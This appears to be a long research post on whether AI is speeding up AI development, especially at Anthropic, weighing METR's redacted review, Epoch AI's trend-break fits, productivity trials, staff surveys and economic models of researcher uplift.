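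The result went against what METR expected. Each improvement to a model tends to be harder to find than the last, and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR thought a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected little, forecasting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Because METR did not expect a clear acceleration, it was less likely to see one where there was none.

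### What the comparison leaves unexplained

METR's baseline period runs from March 2024, about a month before the break Epoch AI found in the ECI, to October 2025. OpenAI released its preview of o1 six months into that period. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it studied, and concluded that reasoning models had driven it. So METR compared the past year with a period in which progress had already sped up, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI doing research.

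METR's figure of 1.9 therefore describes a second acceleration, on top of the first. It cannot show that AI caused the break in 2024.

The choice of period sets a demanding standard in one way, because a fast rate is harder to double than a slow one. But the baseline may be slower for Anthropic than for the field. Anthropic's first model with extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than halfway through the period. If training models to reason sped up Anthropic's progress from then on, the average over the whole period would be lower than the pace reasoning models alone could sustain, and some of the 1.9 would be a delayed effect of the change in training method.

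METR raises a related worry that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The lower ratio for all developers fits that possibility, because companies that adopted reasoning training earlier would have raised the baseline. But inflated scores at other companies would produce the same ratio.

### Why METR credits AI

METR first examined the most obvious alternative explanation, and it is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster. If compute grew fourfold a year both before and after October 2025, it would account for much of the progress in both periods but none of the difference between them.

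This does not rule out a change in how the company uses its computing power. Moving a larger share into reinforcement learning could produce better models faster even if the total kept growing at the same rate. Epoch estimates that the first round of reasoning training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. METR could look for such a shift because it saw figures for each area of training, but readers cannot, because Anthropic removed the key intermediate measures and the estimates of progress in algorithms.

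The rest of METR's published case for AI speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic's staff. They told METR that AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. They also described early signs that this could change soon. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

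The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal Slack polls, and people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without tools they now use all day. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it gave little weight to a staff survey for that reason, and because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and the same caution applies to the new polls.

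METR then guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. The table shows what an 80% share would mean at the low end, middle and high end of METR's plausible range for the overall pace, with the baseline set at 1.

| Overall pace | Extra pace | AI's part at 80% | Pace without AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
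| 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

On the middle estimate, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 20% faster than before even without AI's help, and AI added the rest of the speedup. The calculation adds the two parts, although they may multiply. In this calculation, uncertainty about the overall pace matters more than uncertainty about AI's share. If the true pace is 1.3 times the earlier one, AI cannot have added more than 0.3, even if it caused the whole acceleration. If the pace is 2 times the earlier one and AI caused only half of the acceleration, it still added 0.5.

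### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in what researchers get done, because their work is only one of the things that make models better. Ajeya Cotra estimates the size of that gain in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and has not seen the unredacted report.

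Cotra treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and the quality of the methods, and assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate. If compute and methods had each provided half of the progress, methods would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods had provided two thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times, partly because some of the acceleration may not come from AI.

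Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research output varies with the square root of each. To improve methods two to three times as fast with the same experiments, researchers would then need four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, and keeping it up takes more and more labour.

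Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff report. Both numbers are rough, so the match gives only modest support to METR's conclusion. That conclusion is also a strong claim, because ten times the labour would achieve more than a staff ten times the size, which would have to divide and coordinate its work. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

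The calculation depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If research output varied with only the cube root of labour, the same gain in methods would require 8 to 27 times as much labour. Anyone who finds even a tenfold increase in labour implausible has reason to suspect that the overall pace has less than doubled, or that AI caused less of the rise than METR thinks.

### METR's own reasons for doubt

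METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since then. Its guess of 80% is for October 2026, whereas the AECI ratio averages over the whole year, including the months when other causes were strong. AI's share of the extra progress over the full year was therefore probably below 80%.

The AECI is another source of doubt because it is made up of well-specified tasks, which Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that Anthropic may not have sped up as much on messy work that is hard to define. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards also works best on tasks with a clear test of success, so someone who credits that training for the faster progress would expect the AECI to rise whether or not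 AI helped with the research.

METR may instead have understated the acceleration if some growth rates have recently risen further, as part of its evidence suggests, or if Anthropic has since automated more of its research. The AECI could also understate the acceleration, because it has at times grown more slowly than the practical effects of Anthropic's models.

METR saw no sign that a lack of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

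### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what might limit progress, and forecasts for future models. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, which they did.

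The redactions make it harder to check what caused the speed-up than how large it was. Readers can at least compare the published AECI figures with public data. They have much less evidence for the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up, and Cotra says that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing it. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also admits that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Even someone who read the full report might therefore reach a different conclusion from METR's.

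Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety rules for powerful models, replied on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his full statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

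McCandlish's argument has some force, because if Anthropic really has found ways to make research faster, publishing them would probably help its competitors. But the claim is still just as hard for outsiders to check. An independent body could see the full evidence without making it public, and Mowshowitz urges the US Congress to subpoena it.

The company's earlier public statements put its progress lower than METR's estimate did. That is some evidence against exaggeration, which some readers may suspect, particularly because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

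### What Anthropic told the public in August

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for the acceleration of research. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automated research caused the increase, rather than computing power or other inputs. The second condition is close to the question that divides the two explanations of the speed-up since 2024, although it concerns a later period.

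Anthropic's public risk report of August described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of the speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true overall factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

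In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

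This was METR's second critical review of the year. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR described roughly that situation, with people still directing the work and AI making them much faster.

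Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In the filing before its planned share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Whether she is right depends on whether the factor is slightly below or slightly above two, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to settle that.

### The companies' own indicators

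Anthropic and OpenAI have also published measures of how much of their work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

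The rise in the index is striking, but its size depends on what counts as leading a piece of work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The record is so short that this extrapolation could easily be wrong by years, especially if the parts of research that are easiest to hand over went first. Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes.

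OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this judgement on its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

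## Whether the speed-up began before reasoning models did

Trend lines for AI capability had already bent upwards by February 2025, and until then AI wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. This timing is evidence against AI-written code as the cause of the bend.

If reasoning models were the cause, the best released models should have begun to improve faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The change might have come somewhat later on long software tasks, since companies first had to build suitable exercises and checkers. If AI-assisted research was the cause, the speed-up should have come later still, because coding agents, which write, run and fix code with little supervision, came into wide use only in 2025, and faster research takes months to show up in a released model. A speed-up that began in the spring of 2024 would be about five months too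 early for the first explanation and about a year too early for the second.

### Fitting a trend break

Epoch AI gives the fullest account of how it dated the bend in the ECI. It took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. To those 17 scores it fitted a line with one bend:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t - \tau)$$

Here *y* is the score, *t* is the release date and *τ* is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before *τ*, so the line rises by *b* points a year until then and by *b* + *c* points a year afterwards. The two parts must meet at *τ*, so the line cannot jump there. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for *τ*, found the best *a*, *b* and *c* for each, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error.

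A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also compared the two using the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalize each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and the bent line scored 43.6 against 48.8 on the Akaike criterion and 47.0 against 50.4 on the Bayesian. Epoch then redrew the 17 points at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and refitted both lines each time. The bent line scored better 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% on the Bayesian.

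The best estimate for the start of the speed-up was 8 April 2024. The rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, 24 days after the end of the date interval.

Epoch's published scores favour April over September as the date of the bend, but don't settle the matter. Refitting the line with the bend fixed at 12 September makes the sum of squared errors about 15% larger than at the April date. If the errors are normally distributed, the 17 scores are about three times as probable with an April bend as with a September one.

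### The published dates

Epoch based the ECI on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which separately searched for a break on an earlier version of the scale. Epoch also fitted METR's time horizons. The last column of the table gives the rate of progress after the break divided by the rate before it.

| Data | Fit | Date of break | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI | 8 April 2024 | 1.85 |
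| Forerunner of the ECI | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | March or April 2024 | 1.95 |
| METR time horizons | Epoch AI | October 2024 | about 1.4 |

The first two rows agree closely, but they use much the same models and benchmarks, so the second adds little evidence. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also tested its detector on synthetic data with no acceleration. The detector falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. The paper recommends using the detector only to flag possible accelerations for a closer look.

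Estimates of when the speed-up began differ even when they all use METR's data. Independent analysts fitted a bent line to METR's time horizons and put the break in February or March 2024, more than half a year before Epoch's date. One of them repeated the fit, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, and 90% of the resulting dates fell between the start of 2023 and mid-May 2024.

A disagreement this large is less surprising given how few models there are. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They wrote that the faster recent trend might be noise, and left it to future work to test for a change in slope. The horizons are also estimates, and a main author of the original paper wrote in a note that METR (2026) published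 in January that many people overstate their precision. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) has since proposed new estimates from the same data. The early end of the series is especially weak because METR did not re-measure any model from before 2023 when it moved to its larger set of tasks. The long trend line therefore joins old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new measurements of later models.

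With so few points, curves of very different shapes can look reasonable. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 of METR's record-setting models. The curve has no break in 2024, and its growth starts to slow in June 2025. With errors measured in minutes, it fitted the horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, although the paper notes that the two fits minimise different errors and so aren't directly comparable. An S-curve's growth starts to slow at half its final height, so this one implied a ceiling of a few hours, which METR's estimates for later models have already passed.

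The paper's fuller model fits separate curves for base models and reasoning. In it, the base models' growth starts to slow on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview came out. If that is right, base models were still improving quickly for most of 2024, so we would expect some fast progress before o1.

### Eight curves and four measures

A bent line answers only the question of when the slope changed, on the assumption that it changed once. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI asked which of several shapes predicts new models best. It tried eight:

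- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one bend
- five curves that steepen smoothly, the most extreme of which runs off to infinity at a finite date

Epoch fitted these to four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared four versions of each measure. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records, and the fourth drew a sloping line from each record to the next. The last two versions are daily, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

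Epoch compared the curves by fitting each one to the data up to a certain date, measuring how well it predicted the models of the next six months, then moving the date forward and repeating. It also checked whether the best-predicting curve changed when a single model, or a tenth of the days, was left out. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of those trials counted as one of the best.

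Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Epoch reports that its broad conclusions held across all four ways of preparing the data.

WeirdML was the exception, in that a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real break.

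This is good evidence that reasoning models belong on a separate trend line. It is weaker evidence about the shape of overall progress, because on any one measure several of the smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well. The rival explanation, that AI gradually became more useful to researchers, would produce a smooth curve like these, with no break date. The split between two kinds of model also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch drew it in 2026, knowing which models had turned out to matter.

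### Faster progress without reasoning

Epoch AI repeated the two-line comparison with ECI scores from September 2026. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already about 4.7 points higher, or roughly nine months of progress on the non-reasoning line.

For simplicity, Epoch counted every model up to GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as non-reasoning, except for seven it named, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It counted every later model as reasoning. The slower trend line therefore ends in February 2025 and is based on ten models.

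Those ten models did not improve at a steady 6 points a year. The table below shows the rate for each part of the period, calculated from Epoch's scores.

| Best non-reasoning models | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 126.2 to 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.5 to 130.0 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 130.0 to 137.6 | 11.1 |
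| The whole period | 126.2 to 137.6 | 5.8 |

After a year with almost no progress, ordinary models began to gain about 11 points a year in the spring of 2024, compared with 14 for reasoning models. The gains began with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which all came out before o1-preview and were not trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These three models are why the bent line breaks in April.

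The last row of models is harder to interpret because, by late 2024, developers could train ordinary models on answers that reasoning models had written. Reasoning training may therefore explain some of the later gain, though not the gain before September.

### Possible answers to the anomaly

Non-reasoning models may have been catching up. GPT-4 was so far ahead that for nearly a year no other model clearly beat it. Once competitors reached its level, the record began to rise again, and it rose quickly because there was lost ground to make up. Over the whole period, non-reasoning models gained 5.8 points a year, while GPT-4 had gained about 7 over GPT-3.5, its predecessor from a year earlier. On this reading, non-reasoning models returned to their old trend in 2024 after a pause, rather than speeding up.

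Time horizons support the view that the speed-up did not begin before reasoning models. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29.6 minutes. Horizons therefore doubled about every eight months, slightly slower than the long-run pace. From o1-preview to GPT-5, they doubled about every four months on the same tasks. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4's horizon is only 3.5 minutes. If Claude's figure stayed the same, the earlier doubling time would be a little over six months, which is still close to the long-run pace.

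The anomaly also depends on small differences between uncertain scores. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each have a 90% interval about six points wide, while the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 3.5 points. The year before that rise looks flat largely because the first GPT-4 scored 126.2, more than four points above the version OpenAI released three months later. If that first score is too high, progress in 2023 was faster than it looks and the later speed-up was smaller.

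One of the 17 points behind the April date also looks misdated. Epoch's data for that fit give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. In Epoch's newer table, the May version scores 127.2, and a version released on 24 September scores 132.7. Giving a September model a May date would make progress before o1 look faster than it was, but replacing that point with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the record-holder moves the best-fitting date only to early May.

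The best reason not to take the April date literally is probably that the two parts of the fitted line have to meet. Epoch's comparison suggests that reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, and a line that cannot jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level. If the reasoning and non-reasoning lines are extended, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A bent line fitted to such data would put the break between February and September, even if nothing had changed before September.

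Two other replies are weaker. Epoch dated the ECI's break using only the record-setting models, so the April date can't come from drawing a sloping line between releases, which can make a jump look like a gradual climb that began earlier. Models from before 2023 have very uncertain scores (GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122), but that affects the size of the acceleration more than its date, and Epoch says its conclusions hardly change when it leaves those models out.

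### Reinforcement learning before o1

The remaining possibility is that the change of method began before OpenAI named it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers used reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents, rewarding them for the outcome of a long series of steps. That would be the same basic method used to train o1, but it wouldn't have to produce a long chain of thought.

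Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this best. Epoch estimates that Anthropic trained it with about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵, with an interval that includes 2.7 × 10²⁵. The June 2024 model's time horizon on METR's original tasks was more than three times as long as GPT-4's with roughly the same training computation, so something other than scale had improved.

The October version did better than o1-preview on METR's tasks, although o1-preview had been trained to reason. Its time horizon was 29.6 minutes, compared with 22.2 for o1-preview, and it succeeded 11% of the time on seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research, compared with 2%. On the ECI, which leans more towards mathematics and reasoning, o1-preview scored 1.5 points higher than the October version, and the full o1 more than eight points higher. These results are consistent with the October version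 having been trained with reinforcement learning on software tasks.

A model trained on better data, or on more code, would show the same result. Anthropic has not published enough detail about how it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to tell which explanation is right, and the intervals for the two horizons overlap almost completely. If "reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards" can include any undisclosed training from 2023 onwards, no start date for the speed-up could count against that explanation.

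### Which explanation the dates count against

The dates weaken the reasoning explanation but don't rule it out. The claim that the whole speed-up began with o1 is hard to defend on the ECI, where three ordinary models had already started the climb. The explanation holds up better if it claims only that ordinary models recovered in the spring of 2024 from a flat year, perhaps with some help from early reinforcement learning, and that reasoning models raised both the level and the slope that autumn. Epoch's October date for time horizons fits this version well, as does the two-line model's success on three of four measures.

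AI-assisted research is harder to defend than reasoning models as an explanation of the 2024 break, because the models of that spring came from earlier research, which people did with the weaker tools of 2023 and early 2024. Moving the break to October, the latest published date, doesn't help much, because agents were still months away from wide use. If progress sped up gradually, there is no break to date, but the explanation still requires AI to have been speeding up research noticeably by 2024. If AI has made progress faster, the evidence has to come from a later period.

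## How much AI sped up research in 2024, 2025 and 2026

If AI-assisted research were the only reason the ECI's pace rose in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, it would have had to make progress nearly 1.9 times as fast. No estimate of AI's help in 2024 or 2025 comes near that. Estimates for 2026 range from 1.15 times to well over 2 times, depending on who is estimating and whether they mean one researcher's output or a whole company's progress.

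### What a 5% speed-up can explain

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why the company with the best coding model doesn't pull away from its rivals if such models help so much. Amodei guessed that coding models were giving a "total factor" speed-up of 15 to 20%, and that six months earlier it had been about 5%, too little to matter. Economists use "total factor" for a gain in output from all inputs combined, so he probably meant the company's overall progress rather than the speed of its programmers.

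Suppose progress without AI would have stayed at 8 points a year. A 5% speed-up adds 0.4 points, and the trend gained 7.

| Speed-up from AI | Points added to a pace of 8 a year | Share of the 7-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 6% |
| 15% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 20% | 1.6 | 23% |
| 87.5% | 7 | 100% |

This calculation treats ECI points as proportional to research speed, with no delay between faster research and better models. It also adds AI's contribution to the old pace, but the two causes might multiply. If reasoning models raised the pace and AI then multiplied the result, the pace without AI would be 15/1.05, or 14.3 points, in the first case and 15/1.2, or 12.5 points, in the third. AI would then account for 0.7 or 2.5 of the 7 points. Multiplying gives AI a larger share than adding does, but even in the third case that share is little more than a third of the speed-up.

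Even that third relies on a figure from the wrong period. The 20% is Amodei's figure for February 2026, but Epoch's data for the 15-point slope end in December 2025. By Amodei's account, the speedup from AI was 5% or less for most of the time between April 2024 and the end of 2025, so 0.4 points is a better estimate and may still be too high.

Amodei was guessing and gave no method. His company sells coding tools, which gives him a reason to exaggerate, so a figure as low as 5% is somewhat credible. But a low figure also helped him explain to Patel why rivals had kept up.

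### METR's trial of early 2025

The best direct measurement from that period is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers were paid $150 an hour to work on their own projects. They wrote down each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it, then recorded how long it took. Because the draw was random, the tasks done with and without AI should have been about equally hard.

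With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

When Patel raised this result, Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous and showed up every few months in new models. But Anthropic was also releasing better models every few months in 2025, when by his own estimate AI was adding 5%, so regular releases don't show whether AI's contribution is large or small.

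The sixteen programmers in the trial maintained code they knew well, so they are a poor sample of AI company staff, who write a lot of new code for experiments. Some of the slowdown also came from inexperience with the tools. Still, the trial used models from about the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were better than any that researchers had in 2024. If those tools slowed down good programmers, the weaker tools of 2024 are unlikely to have nearly doubled the speed of AI research.

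### Why the second trial couldn't settle it

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to measure the effect of newer tools. It published the results in February 2026 but warned readers not to rely on them (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks, and they were paid $50 an hour, less than in the first trial.

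| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals include no effect. METR nonetheless thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these figures, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were dropping out. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made that worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

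A few such tasks can change the result a lot. For example, suppose a developer has 100 hours of work to do by hand, made up of 80 hours of ordinary tasks that AI shortens by 4% and one 20-hour task that AI finishes in two hours. With AI, the work takes 78.8 hours, a saving of 21%. If the developer never submits the 20-hour task, the trial will measure a saving of 4%.

METR lists several smaller problems:

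- Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
- Some worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken them.
- Some produced work of different quality with AI, such as more documentation or more tests.
- Some chose different kinds of task once they had agents, so time saved in the trial may not match value gained outside it.

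The missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias. But in its February progress report, METR goes further than the trial results and says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". It bases that judgement on conversations with the participants as well as on the timings.

Trials like this will get harder to run. As tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, and doing a task by hand will take longer relative to doing it with AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would stop people from holding tasks back but would discourage even more of them from joining.

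### Why surveys give higher numbers

After its trial ran into problems, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. It asked how much AI increased both the speed and the value of their work. One question about value was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answer was a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on the wording, and 3 times in speed. For the same value question, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

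The respondents' answer for March 2025 can be compared with the first trial, which was under way that month and found that AI slowed developers down. The respondents were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But the developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their own tasks. They thought it had cut the time they took by about 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, so their tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If people in 2026 misjudged by the same factor, a perceived gain of 2 times would be a real gain of about 1.3 times. Nobody has measured whether the error has grown or shrunk since the trial.

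Speed also overstates value because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. METR gives the example of someone who starts spending a tenth of the week making small websites that would take 30 times as long without AI. Measured by how long the work would have taken without AI, that week's output is 3.9 times as large (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the websites are nearly worthless and the rest of the work goes no faster.

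METR also checked the seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could find public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more, thought a fifth really did have agents doing a lot of work, and couldn't judge the other two. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains in value of any group. They may be better calibrated than other people, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample probably leans towards those with strong views on AI.

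Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have these weaknesses and others. The ones it published for two Opus models covered fewer than 20 people each. When METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A later Slack poll, for Claude Mythos Preview, had 130 respondents and produced the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported in April. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated October's twelvefold answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company.

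The increase in reported help between the 2025 and 2026 surveys is more believable than the amount reported in either year. People with the same biases in both years reported more help in 2026, which agrees with Amodei's guess and with the results for returning developers in METR's trial.

### From eight times the code to faster research

Anthropic's figures for merged code don't depend on self-reports. Kwa used the eightfold rise in code per person to estimate researcher uplift, meaning how much more each researcher gets done.

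An eightfold rise in the amount of code does not mean that researchers write code eight times as fast. If they needed as much code for each idea as before, the faster coding would raise their output of code only about 1.8 times. To produce eight times as much, they must be using far more code for each idea. Kwa assumes they do this because the extra code is worth having.

The simplest model of this is a production function, a formula for how much research comes out of given amounts of coding and other work:

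$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is research output, *q<sub>n</sub>* is the amount of code, *q<sub>o</sub>* is the amount of everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues) and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa takes *β* to be one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. If AI helps only with code and code goes up by a factor of *M*, output goes up by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. If *M* is 8, output goes up by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

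This version, known as Cobb-Douglas, assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Economists write this as *σ*. At a low *σ*, the two are like left and right shoes, and more code is nearly useless without more of everything else. At a high *σ*, one can largely replace the other. In the general version, if AI makes coding *g* times faster per hour, the uplift *U* and the rise in code are

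$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Kwa fixed *M* at 8 and solved for the rest.

| *σ* | Speed-up of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
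| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row, although the rows describe very different ways of working. In the first, coding has become almost instant and researchers spend their time on other things, while in the last they do almost nothing but code. Kwa points out that the agreement is partly luck, because the effect of *σ* nearly cancels when *M* is close to *e* squared, about 7.4. At a much higher *M*, the uplift would depend much more on *σ*.

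He then dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. If it helps much less with high-stakes code, such as the code for a large training run, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. So every version of the model gives an uplift above 2, and none includes help with work other than coding. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise to 3.22.

### Objections to counting lines

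A line of code written in 2026 is probably worth less than an older one, though these models treat them as equal. In METR's first trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task with it. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by 1.83, the middle of that range, which reduces it to about 4.4. His model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, which is no longer clearly above 2.

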